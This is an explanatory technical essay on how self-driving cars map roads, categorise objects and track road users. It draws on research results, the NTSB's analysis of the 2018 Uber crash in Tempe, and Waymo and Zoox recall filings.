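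Satellite images show the road without anyone having to draw each lane. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines them with camera images and weights each source, place by place, by the network's confidence in it. On the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes, its best version scored 54.9, against 45.8 for MapLightning, which uses only cameras. When all six cameras were blanked out, a faster version of ReSMap fell only from 47.3 to 40.1, about what MapTracker scores on the same split with working cameras (40.3). Satellite images can therefore supply much of the road's layout when the cameras fail, but they can be out of date, and the car would still need another way to detect pedestrians.

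Navigation maps add less detail. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, adding one raised HDMapNet's score from 27.7 to 30.7. Navigation maps are mainly useful for the route, since no sensor can show which exit the passenger wants. *SD-RouteFusion* (2026) uses such routes to predict the car's own path, with an extended dataset of 480,000 scenarios from ten European countries and the United States. Some of the routes are wrong because the map is outdated or the car has misjudged its position. The developers kept these cases in the data because a real car would encounter them too.

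### Forecasting traffic from an imperfect map

A planner uses lane lines partly to predict where other vehicles will go, so an error in the map can carry over into the forecast. If the network draws a kerb across an open lane, the predictor may forecast that the car ahead will turn.

The first results were encouraging. *VectorMapNet* (2022) compared three-second forecasts made with no map, with the true map and with a predicted one. The predicted map greatly improved on having no map, and its share of missed forecasts differed from the true map's by only 0.2 percentage points. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) cites a less favourable study, in which Xu and colleagues found that carefully made HD maps consistently gave better forecasts than online maps or no map.

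A higher map score doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Gu and colleagues connected four versions of mapping networks to two predictors, HiVT and DenseTNT, and counted a miss when all six predicted paths ended more than 2 metres from the true endpoint. MapTRv2's map score was ten points higher than MapTR's, yet DenseTNT missed 41% of the time with MapTRv2's maps and 35% with MapTR's. Forecasts improved most when the mapping network also drew lane centrelines. DenseTNT then missed 15% of the time, compared with 19% when it had the true centrelines. Gu and colleagues attribute the lower miss rate to the network often drawing several centrelines in one lane, which gave DenseTNT more endpoints to choose from. These tests used the original nuScenes validation streets, so the maps were better than a car would get in a new town.

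Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on new streets with HiVT. MapLightning's map score was 32.4, compared with 18.0 for MapTRv2, but using its maps reduced the average error of the best forecast path only from 43.5 to 40.6 centimetres. I suspect a three-second forecast is too short to show how much a map helps. Most vehicles carry on much as before in that time, so their recent motion is enough to predict them. In Waymo's eight-second task, more of them would reach a junction, where the layout matters more.

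Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, found some support for this. They divided scenes by how much the car's rate of turning changed between the past two seconds and the next two. Giving the predictor the uncertainty of each map point improved forecasts when the turning rate changed a lot, for example where a straight road began to curve. In the steadiest half of the scenes, it made forecasts worse by about 2 millimetres on average. Their method makes one forecast with the uncertainty and one without, and learns how to weight them.

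If a network places the near end of a lane edge too far left, the rest of the edge is probably too far left too. Earlier methods treated the error at each point as independent, which allows for zigzag lanes that don't exist on real roads. In *Uncertainty Matters*, Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) also model shared patterns of error, such as a shift or bend of the whole line, and report better forecasts on nuScenes. A planner could use the same information to slow down when the lane's path is uncertain.

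### Cars that drive without an HD map

Several companies already sell or operate cars that don't need an HD map, but these cars still use some kind of stored map. Sun and colleagues make the same point about "map-free" research, citing a system Wayve described in 2019 that relied on a satnav map. The table includes Waymo for comparison.

| System | Stored map | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD in customers' cars | Navigation map and route | Sold as supervised |
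| Tesla robotaxis | Navigation map and route | Driverless in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June 2026 |
| Wayve on Uber in London | Navigation map, as of 2019 | A licensed driver supervises |
| City driving from Huawei, XPeng and Li Auto | Navigation map | Launched as supervised |
| Waymo robotaxis | HD map, used as a prior | Driverless |

Huawei, XPeng and Li Auto introduced city driving without HD maps in 2023 and 2024. But a system without an HD map may still use lane-level data. Leapmotor, another Chinese carmaker, includes Baidu's lane-level map in its driving system. Such a map may be less precise than a full HD map, but someone still has to keep it current.

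It is largely settled that supervised cars can drive in cities without an HD map, since the driver can correct a wrong guess about a hidden lane. Tesla's robotaxis show that driverless service without an HD map is also possible, but they don't yet show that it is as safe as Waymo's service or that it would work equally well in a city where Tesla has little data.

Lilja and colleagues found that a network trained on many recordings of the same streets can memorise their layout. Robotaxis that stay within a few cities may benefit from this. Their network would then contain a kind of map that could go out of date, but engineers couldn't inspect it or correct a single junction. Wayve's drives in more than 500 cities suggest that learned driving doesn't depend on memorised streets, although a person supervised those drives. A more direct test would compare how often the same driverless system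 fails on streets inside and outside its training data.

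## Objects that fit no category

A car that maps the road as it drives can detect a lane that nobody surveyed, but it can only label objects using categories that engineers chose before training the detector. The software either gives any other object the nearest label or misses it. A wrong label matters because other parts of the system use it to predict how the object will move and to decide how much room to leave.

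### Making the list

Engineers choose categories according to which differences should change how the car drives. A van and a saloon car need much the same treatment, so many lists put them together. A school bus is shaped like other buses, but American drivers generally have to stop for one when its red lights flash. The main public datasets draw these lines in different places, as their treatment of someone riding an electric scooter shows:

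| Dataset | Categories | Label for an e-scooter rider |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 23, which the detection benchmark reduces to ten | "Personal mobility", with rider and scooter in one box; the benchmark leaves it out |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | A "wheeled rider" on a "wheeled device" |
| Waymo Open Dataset | Vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, plus signs | Pedestrian |

A longer list of categories preserves more distinctions but gives the detector fewer examples of each category, and very few of some. The nuScenes benchmark leaves out wheelchairs, pushchairs and animals, so a detector could get a perfect score without detecting any of them.

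Labellers need written rules for doubtful cases. For example, someone pushing a bicycle could be labelled as a pedestrian, a cyclist, or a pedestrian with a separate bicycle. If two labellers choose differently, the network receives contradictory labels for the same kind of object.

After training, engineers attach expected behaviour to each category. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, publish the numbers that their experimental planner uses. It surrounds every object with a risk field, which is highest at the object's centre. At a sideways distance d from the centre:

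risk = A × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

A sets the height of the field and σ sets its spread. For a pedestrian at medium risk, A is 4 and σ is 1.1 times the person's width plus 1.7 metres. For a car at medium risk, A is 3 and σ is 1.1 times the width plus 0.1 metres. Two metres to the side of a person 0.6 metres wide, the risk is about 2.8 if the person is labelled a pedestrian and 0.09 if labelled a car. Mislabelling the person as a car cuts the estimated risk by a factor of 30, even though the position and size are correct.

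### What one new category requires

Suppose a company decides to give e-scooter riders their own category, separate from pedestrians. Its archive holds 2 million labelled pedestrians, and one in 400 is on a scooter. Someone has to find and relabel those 5,000 riders, because otherwise the network would be trained on some riders labelled as pedestrians and others labelled as riders. At five seconds each, checking the whole archive would take about 2,800 hours. Software could cut this to 140 hours by selecting the 5% most likely to be riders, but it would probably miss the most unusual ones, which are the most useful for training the detector.

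The new category can also make detection worse. Say the old detector gave a distant rider a score of 0.5 for "pedestrian", and the new one gives 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "scooter rider". If the system keeps only boxes that score at least 0.35, as Autoware's does by default, the rider disappears from the list. Engineers have to adjust the thresholds and test the other categories again.

Every later stage needs changes too. A tracker tuned for walking pace may lose a rider travelling at 25 km/h. The predictor has to allow for someone who uses the road, the cycle lane and the pavement within a few seconds, and the map may need to record which lanes scooters can legally use. The planner needs a passing distance. In Janssen and colleagues' design, each category has three levels of risk with three numbers each, so a new category would require nine values. The simulator needs scooter riders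 who behave realistically, and scores from before the change are no longer strictly comparable with later ones.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, reconstructed what the software recorded. Uber had surveyed the route for an HD map, and the sensors reported no faults. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h in the right-hand lane, and she was crossing from its left.

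Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". For most categories, it predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that category, such as following the lane. Whenever an object's category changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and started the prediction over.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
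| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

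The woman walked steadily across the road throughout. The software needed only two sightings under the same label to predict a moving path, but if the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", it used the goal attached to that label and predicted a path along the lane instead of across it. The label "other" had no goal, so the software treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking.

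The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if the label stayed the same. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

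A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could probably have prevented the crash. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was still about 48 metres away. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too close to stop in time. The software then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard when that could only reduce the severity of a collision.

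According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not the labels. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Labeling errors would matter even more in a driverless car, which has no operator to make up for them.

Uber's main change to prediction was to make the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Uber also removed the one-second delay. When it ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version contained other improvements, so the test doesn't show how much the retained positions contributed. The test also used a crash that Uber's engineers had already studied.

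### What the recall filings describe

American robotaxi operators report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. The form has a field for the cause, but Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gave no cause there in any of the seven filings below. Most of their descriptions of the defects suggest a cause other than a missing category.

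The clearest failure to recognise a hazard involved smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty vehicle that entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox wrote that its software might not detect and respond to such smoke. Smoke has no fixed outline, so it would be awkward to represent as a category with a box around it.

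Closed freeway lanes combine both kinds of failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo attributed this to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. A detector can label every cone correctly and still miss the closure, because the row of cones marks the closure rather than any single cone.

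Waymo updated its software in June, but eleven more incidents involving closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo then stopped all freeway trips and recalled 4,488 vehicles. A second recall concerned people directing traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026; Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). A short list of categories would label such a person a pedestrian, whereas Argoverse 2 has a separate category for official signallers. Neither article gives a technical cause, so the label may not have been the problem.

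In Waymo's 2024 recall over a utility pole, the software had detected the object but misjudged its importance. One of its cars hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- Perception gave the pole a low "damage score".
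- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo corrected both the software and the map. A better map alone might have prevented the crash, but the car would then have depended on someone having drawn that edge. The safety blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how a low score for poles got through peer review, simulation and road tests. The post suggests that the car could pass the pole in normal driving and failed only when it had to pull over.

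Gates and chains are harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with such barriers, none of which caused injuries. It attributes them to how the software detected or responded to the barrier, but does not specify which applied in each collision.

Three other recalls involved objects or hazards that the cars had, as far as the filings show, identified correctly:

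| Recall | What the car met | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A pickup towed backwards and at an angle | The software predicted its motion incorrectly |
| December 2025 | A school bus with its red lights flashing | The car stopped or slowed, then moved off so as not to hold up the bus or another priority vehicle |
| May 2026 | A flooded lane on a faster road | The car detected the water and slowed, but did not stop |

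Waymo considered the pickup's configuration exceptionally rare, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records that a second Waymo hit the same truck a few minutes after the first. Cars that run the same software misjudge the same objects, so several of them can hit a hazard that stays on the road.

The school bus case shows how a rule can fail without anyone changing it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had features that kept them from obstructing buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users, and the software then more often classified the car as obstructing the bus. Waymo responded by giving staying stopped priority over not obstructing the bus. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished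 installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…*.

The flood recall, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), also concerns the response. It describes an interim remedy that keeps cars away from faster roads where and when flooding is more likely, partly through changes to the map.

A longer list of categories would have done little to prevent the failures involving the bus, the water or the pickup. These filings can't show how common each kind of failure is, because they cover only defects that the companies found serious enough to report. The filings discussed here also leave out other kinds of failure. For example, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns losing track of a person lying beside a stopped vehicle.

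### Catch-all categories and unfamiliar objects

The simplest remedy is a category for everything else. Uber's failed because the software assumed that anything in it would stay still. Predicting motion from the object's measured velocity is a better default, but it doesn't help when a stationary object is about to move.

It is not practical for the planner to assume the worst about every unidentified object. An object that might set off at 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds. On a street with two 3.5-metre lanes, the planner would have to treat a cardboard box on the kerb as blocking both. It needs some information about what the object is, if only to separate things that might move by themselves from things that won't.

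Another approach is to train software to detect unfamiliar objects or situations, so that the car can slow down or ask for help. This is difficult because, as Janssen and colleagues point out, learned shortcuts can make a network overconfident in a new scene. A network that misclassifies an overturned trailer as a wall may give "wall" a high score and fail to flag the trailer as unfamiliar.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose one object in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the software flags 95% of those along with 0.1% of ordinary objects. It would raise about 105 false alarms for every true one. That is too many for stopping the car, but it may be acceptable for choosing which recordings to keep. Wang and colleagues recommend using such detectors both to switch the car to a safer behaviour when the shift from its training data is severe and to store examples for engineers to label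 for the next round of training.

Janssen and colleagues check a learned planner's path against their risk fields and traffic rules, and a rule-based planner takes over if the path looks too risky. The method therefore does not have to decide whether a scene is unfamiliar. In simulated junctions where ordinary or emergency vehicles ran a red light, the method cut collisions by 89% compared with the learned planner alone.

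The result supports keeping explicit rules for rare situations but is weak evidence about unrecognised objects. The simulator supplied each vehicle's true speed and lane, and correctly labelled the emergency vehicles. A real car would have to work these out from its sensors, and if it mistook an ambulance for a van, it would apply the wrong priority rule.

### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid can represent an object without having a category for it. Dal'Col and colleagues describe a three-dimensional version whose cells are small cubes. A planner can avoid a fallen ladder simply because the cells ahead are occupied. The training data can also be cheaper. One network in their survey learns by forecasting the next lidar scans, so it needs no object labels.

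A top-down grid loses most vertical detail, so a barrier arm one metre above the road may look the same as a sign hanging safely at five metres. Dividing the space into cubes preserves this difference but requires far more computation. Covering a square 154 metres across to a height of 6 metres takes about 2.2 million cubes with 40-centimetre sides, or about 140 million with 10-centimetre sides.

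Smaller cubes don't help if the sensor misses the object. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them at 30 metres is about 10 centimetres. Few beams would hit a chain 2 centimetres thick, and a filter that removes stray points might delete the points they produce. A grid may therefore be of limited use for detecting the chains in Waymo's recall, even though they seem an ideal case for it.

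For several of the other recalls, even an accurate grid would mislead the planner. The gap between two cones and the space above floodwater are both empty, so a closed lane or a flooded road looks open. A school bus fills the same cells whether or not its lights are flashing. Smoke can reflect laser light and fill cells that a car could drive through, though the danger may be a firefighter hidden inside it.

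Waymo's software had already detected the pole, so a filled cell would have added nothing unless the planner treated every filled cell as solid. With that rule, the car would also brake for steam, tall grass and plastic bags. To avoid that, engineers need something like a damage score, which can be wrong.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes grids whose cells also record the motion of their contents. This might have helped in Tempe, because recording the woman's sideways movement would not have required a stable label. It might also have helped with the towed pickup, which was not travelling in the direction its shape suggested. Adding categories to the cells brings back the taxonomy, but a mislabelled object still appears in the grid as occupied space.

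### Names from outside the list

Vision-language models, like the one Waymo uses for rare scenes, can describe things that engineers never listed. Their general knowledge seems more useful than a grid for smoke, closure signs and police officers, where the right response depends on what the scene means.

If a language model takes one second to answer, a car at 72 km/h travels 20 metres in that time. That delay would be acceptable for a lane closure visible from 200 metres, but not for a child stepping out from behind a van. Hu and colleagues describe "dual-system" designs in which the language model gives slower guidance and a separate planner controls the car. In one of them, DriveVLM, the language model produces a written decision and a conventional planner calculates the path.

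Identifying an object is also not enough to plan a path around it. If the model reports "a pickup being towed backwards", the planner still needs a prediction that the truck will follow the tow vehicle and swing wide. The model could supply that too, but Janssen and colleagues chose not to use such a model in their safety layer because these models can be slow and can hallucinate. If one mistakenly reported a police officer, the car could stop in a live lane.

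Waymo described its vision-language model in December 2025, and the freeway incidents followed in 2026. The incidents do not show whether the model helped, because Waymo did not say in its filing whether the cars involved used it, and nobody outside the company can count the incidents it may have prevented.

### Do learned systems escape the problem?

A driving network without a taxonomy has no fixed list of categories, so no object can fall outside it. The Tempe crash supports this argument, because Uber's designers had left out a fairly common situation, people walking in the road away from a crosswalk. The city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on a stretch of about 150 metres without pavements near the crash site, though an event nearby probably raised the number. Human drivers slow down for people in the road every day, so a network trained on a large set of recordings could learn to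 do the same without anyone having planned for it.

The towed pickup is a different problem, because a learned predictor could easily make the same mistake as Waymo's software. Almost every moving vehicle in a training set travels in roughly the direction its wheels and body point. Wang and colleagues stress that every dataset is finite and that deployed cars will meet kinds of road user they have not seen. Hu and colleagues describe networks that turn images directly into driving commands as fragile in rare situations.

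Whether a hazard is too rare to collect examples of depends on the size of the fleet. If a hazard appears once in a million hours of driving, Tesla's fleet, which drives about 4.4 million hours a day, would encounter it about 1,600 times a year. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, at an average of 20 miles per hour, come to about 10 million hours, which would give about ten examples in total. Tesla therefore has an advantage with hazards this rare, provided it can find them among the ordinary driving.

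Finding training examples of unusual objects partly reintroduces a list of categories, because Tesla's triggers and Mobileye's Meteor both search for particular kinds of scene. Leaving a kind of scene out of the search does less damage than leaving a category out of the car's software, because the network may still respond sensibly to something it has rarely seen.

The Tempe crash also shows how much it can help investigators that explicit systems are easier to debug. The NTSB could follow Uber's mistake from one tenth of a second to the next because the software had recorded a label and a predicted path each time either changed. If the log had held only embeddings and a steering command, investigators could have seen that the car failed to brake, but they would have had to run experiments on the network to find out why.

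## What a tracked-object list leaves out

Investigators could follow the log from the Tempe crash because Uber's software had reduced the scene to a list of objects. A planner that works only from such a list misses anything the list has no field for. It also depends on a tracker, which can lose a person for a second or get their speed wrong.

### How a tracker builds the list

*3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple tracker that later researchers have often used as a baseline. The tracker detects objects in each frame and then links them across frames. This general method is still the leading approach in video tracking, according to *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026).

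In Weng and colleagues' main dataset, a new lidar scan arrives every 0.1 seconds. A detector gives each object a box with a position, size, heading and confidence score. The tracker then takes four steps:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now, assuming that the object has kept the same speed and direction.
2. It pairs predictions with detections using the Hungarian algorithm, which also pairs lines when mapping networks are trained. It rejects any pair that is too far apart, with a limit of 1 metre for pedestrians and 6 metres for cyclists.
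3. A Kalman filter updates each paired track. The new estimate is an average of the prediction and the detection, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain.
4. The tracker creates a track when an unpaired detection finds a match in each of the next three frames, and deletes a track after two frames without a match.

The detector's boxes don't include speed. The tracking filter estimates an object's speed from how its position changes between frames, so deleting the object's track also deletes its speed estimate.

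The thresholds in the fourth step are compromises between missed cars and false detections. When Weng and colleagues required one match instead of three, missed cars fell from 788 to 693, but false detections rose from 365 to 797. Keeping unmatched tracks for three frames instead of two reduced misses only to 775 and raised false detections to 503.

### A pedestrian lost behind a van

Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second when a parked van hides them for just over half a second. With Weng and colleagues' thresholds, the list would change as follows:

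| Time since the last detection | Pedestrian visible? | Entry in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Yes | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.1 to 0.2 s | No | Predicted position, 1.5 m/s |
| 0.3 s | No | Deleted |
| 0.6 s | Yes, 0.9 m further on | None, because the tracker is waiting for three more matches |
| 0.9 s | Yes | New pedestrian, 0 m/s |
| 1.0 s | Yes | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.1 s | Yes | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.2 s | Yes | 1.25 m/s |

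The tracker gives every new track a speed of zero, so at 0.9 seconds a forecast based on the list would show the pedestrian standing still. Two seconds later, the pedestrian will be 3 metres further on, probably in the car's lane. In the 0.9 seconds since the last detection, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has covered 9 metres.

The speeds in the last three rows assume that detected positions are typically wrong by 10 centimetres and that the filter's initial speed estimate of zero has an uncertainty of 1 metre per second. With a larger initial uncertainty, the filter would reach the true speed sooner but would also react more to position errors. Two positions detected 0.1 seconds apart, with the same typical error, give a speed that is typically wrong by 1.4 metres per second, about the pedestrian's walking speed.

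Trackers often delete vehicles from the list while they are still there. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined the CenterPoint tracker on Waymo's data and counted 2,891 cases in which a vehicle's identity changed. In 2,890 of them, the tracker had deleted the vehicle's track too soon. With a tracker that never deletes tracks and keeps predicting where hidden vehicles are, the number fell to 114.

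A tracker that kept the track would have matched the pedestrian in the example to it, because the predicted position would also have moved 0.9 metres. If the pedestrian had stopped behind the van for a full second, the prediction would have been 1.5 metres off, and the tracker would have started a new track. The tracker in *Immortal Tracker* also leaves hidden objects out of its output to avoid false detections, so a planner that used only that output would still have no entry for the pedestrian while the van blocked the view.

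This improvement barely changes a common overall score for trackers, which combines missed objects, false detections and identity changes. For vehicles, the score was 56.4, compared with 56.1 for a similar tracker that deleted tracks after a few frames. Identity changes are rare compared with misses, but a single one can matter a great deal if it involves a pedestrian at the kerb.

Counting missed frames was still the most common way to decide when to delete a track, according to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024). The paper describes an alternative, SimpleTrack, which keeps a track if even a low-confidence detection fits it. *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) describes a multi-camera system that stores the predicted paths of hidden objects. When an object reappears on a matching path, its new track gets the old identity and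 history.

Engineers can also remove the separate tracker. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes networks that forecast directly from detections and shared scene features. Dal'Col and colleagues report that networks combining perception and prediction miss fewer hidden and distant objects because they accumulate evidence over time. But *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compared forecasts with and without tracking and found that careful tracking can improve them considerably, although the forecasts are sensitive to tracking errors.

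Many published forecasting scores don't reflect these problems. Wang and colleagues point out in their review of motion prediction that benchmarks usually give the predictor perfect, noise-free tracks.

### The information argument

Even a perfect tracker produces a summary, and a summary cannot contain more information about the scene than the data it came from. Let Y be something the planner needs to know, such as whether the pedestrian will step into the road. Let X be all the sensor data so far, and let Z be the list that the software computes from X. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory:

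I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

The two sides are equal only if the sensor data add nothing about Y for someone who already has the list.

For example, suppose half of the pedestrians waiting at a kerb are looking at the car, and that 10% of those looking and 50% of the others step out. If the list has no column for gaze, the planner has only the overall rate of 30%, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a pedestrian will step out. With gaze, the average uncertainty is 0.73 bits. If nothing else in the list is related to gaze, no planner can recover the missing 0.15 bits from the list.

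People sometimes read too much into the theorem. It sets no minimum on how much information the list loses, and the list may lose nothing that a given decision needs. The theorem also applies to learned embeddings, since software computes those from sensor data too, but embeddings have the advantage that training can determine what they keep. Nor does the theorem justify removing the list, because a planner that receives both the list and an embedding has at least as much information as one that receives only the embedding.

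An HD map comes from earlier drives, so it can contain facts that are absent from today's sensor data, such as the position of a stop line under snow. The theorem is therefore not an argument against HD maps either.

The inequality also assumes a planner that extracts everything useful from its input, whereas a real network has to learn to do this from limited examples. A pedestrian's speed is implicit in millions of pixels from successive frames, but the list gives it as one number. A planner can therefore drive better from the list than from the pixels, even though the pixels contain more information.

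### What has no column

*MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Waymo researchers, notes that boxes omit a pedestrian's gaze and posture, lane markings, hazardous places and the condition of the road surface. Ice, for example, has no obvious box, but it lengthens the stopping distance of every nearby vehicle. A planner can receive such information separately. In the flooding recall, Waymo's cars slowed in response to water they had detected, so information about the hazard had reached the part of the system that controls speed.

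Lists often leave out uncertainty too. The usual interface passes on only the most likely class and state of each object, according to *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021), and forecasting methods treat these as certain. This would make the hidden pedestrian's return more dangerous. The Kalman filter records that the initial speed of zero is only a guess, but a predictor that receives just "0 m/s" cannot distinguish this pedestrian from one who has been tracked standing still for ten seconds.

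Engineers could add columns for gaze, posture and uncertainty. Each new column would need much the same work as a new category, and Mu and colleagues say that doing this by hand for many concepts takes considerable effort. They instead kept the boxes and let a network learn what to add.

### Waymo's MoST experiment

Mu and colleagues started with Wayformer, a motion-prediction network that takes tracked boxes, the road graph and traffic signals as input. They gave it extra tokens, each a vector describing one piece of the scene.

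The software makes the tokens by first dividing the lidar points into three groups: the ground, split into tiles 10 metres square; the points inside the boxes of detected road users; and everything else, grouped into clusters of neighbouring points. It then finds where each lidar point appears in the camera images and attaches features from an image network trained on a large, general collection of pictures. A smaller network combines these features with the shape and position of each tile, road user or cluster. A scene can have up to 128 tokens for listed road users, 384 for unlisted objects and 256 for the ground.

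The test used Waymo's standard eight-second forecasting task, in which the model predicts six possible paths for each road user. The main score, soft-mAP, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model gives its highest confidence to paths close to the true one.

| Input to the predictor | soft-mAP |
|---|---|
| Boxes, road graph and signals only | 0.411 |
| With all tokens, from one frame | 0.432 |
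| Without tokens for listed road users | 0.427 |
| Without tokens for the ground | 0.424 |
| Without tokens for unlisted objects | 0.411 |
| With all tokens, from eleven frames | 0.438 |

The full set of tokens raised soft-mAP by 6.6%, from 0.411 to 0.438, and reduced the miss rate from 13.5% to 12.4%. Another version reduced the average error of the closest path by 10%, from 58 to 52 centimetres, but its soft-mAP was only 0.421, so no single version achieved both the 6.6% and the 10% improvements.

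The tokens for unlisted objects mattered most. Without them, the gain in soft-mAP disappeared, although the average error of the closest path was still nearly 2 centimetres lower than with no tokens. Removing the tokens for listed road users, the ones that could capture gaze and posture, made the least difference. Mu and colleagues suggest this is because a box is usually enough to describe how a road user moves, and because a scene contains few road users compared with everything else. The experiment is therefore better evidence that leaving objects out of the list hurts predictions than that describing listed ones too briefly does. However, an average over all road users could hide a large benefit in the few seconds when a pedestrian's gaze matters.

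Many of the unlisted objects were probably ordinary. The third group contains every cluster of points that is neither ground nor a detected road user, which must include walls, poles and trees. In one published example, the tokens stopped the model from predicting that a vehicle would drive into a wall after a U-turn. An occupancy grid could supply some of the same information, such as the objects' shape, but image features also helped. Tokens made from lidar alone scored 0.421, while those that also had image features scored 0.432.

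The tokens helped more in difficult scenes. Mu and colleagues selected 4,024 such scenes using the errors of both models, so that the selection wouldn't favour either one. In these scenes, the tokens raised soft-mAP by 12%, from 0.238 to 0.268.

### Missing boxes and missing map segments

Mu and colleagues also tested what happens when the explicit inputs are incomplete. They randomly removed boxes or pieces of the road graph from the validation scenes and measured MoST's soft-mAP:

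| Share removed | Boxes removed | Road graph removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 10% | 0.430 | 0.422 |
| 30% | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| 50% | 0.416 | 0.350 |

Losing half of the boxes lowered the score by 5%, and losing half of the road graph lowered it by 20%, so the tokens did not replace the missing map. This fits the earlier suggestion that maps matter more in eight-second forecasts than in three-second ones. The gaps appeared only in the validation scenes, so a network trained with gaps in the map too might learn to get more of the layout from its sensors.

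Mu and colleagues argue that the tokens make forecasts robust, because MoST with half of the boxes missing did about as well as Wayformer with all of them (0.412 in this comparison). But the published table gives scores with missing inputs only for MoST. Wayformer might also lose little when boxes are missing, since most road users have no effect on one another. With 30% of the road graph missing, MoST already scored somewhat below Wayformer with nothing missing.

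Random removal is also milder than real detection failures, which are more common for distant, hidden or unusual objects. The score covers forecasts for road users in general, so it may hardly change if the one missing box belongs to a pedestrian in front of the car, even though the planner has lost the most important object in the scene.

### Results since MoST

A better-trained model without tokens has since matched MoST. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Wayformer retrained at Waymo without any camera input. It scored 0.446, slightly above MoST's best published result of 0.440. Mu and colleagues' strongest Wayformer had scored 0.424, so retraining the same kind of model raised the score by more than adding tokens had. Tokens might also improve the newer model, but the information missing from the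 list was evidently not the only thing limiting forecasts.

Luo and colleagues then added information in a different form, by asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fixed questions about camera images. For vehicles, the questions covered the type, the turn signals, whether it was an emergency vehicle and what it was likely to do in the next three seconds. For pedestrians, they included whether the person was using something like a scooter and whether they were about to cross. Other questions covered the weather, the time of day and the kind of road.

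The answers raised Wayformer's score from 0.446 to 0.457. In the hardest tenth of scenes, the score rose from 0.305 to 0.330, and the average error of the closest predicted path fell by 8%. Vehicle signals were particularly useful, as the model scored 0.457 with only signals and vehicle type but 0.449 with type and likely intention.

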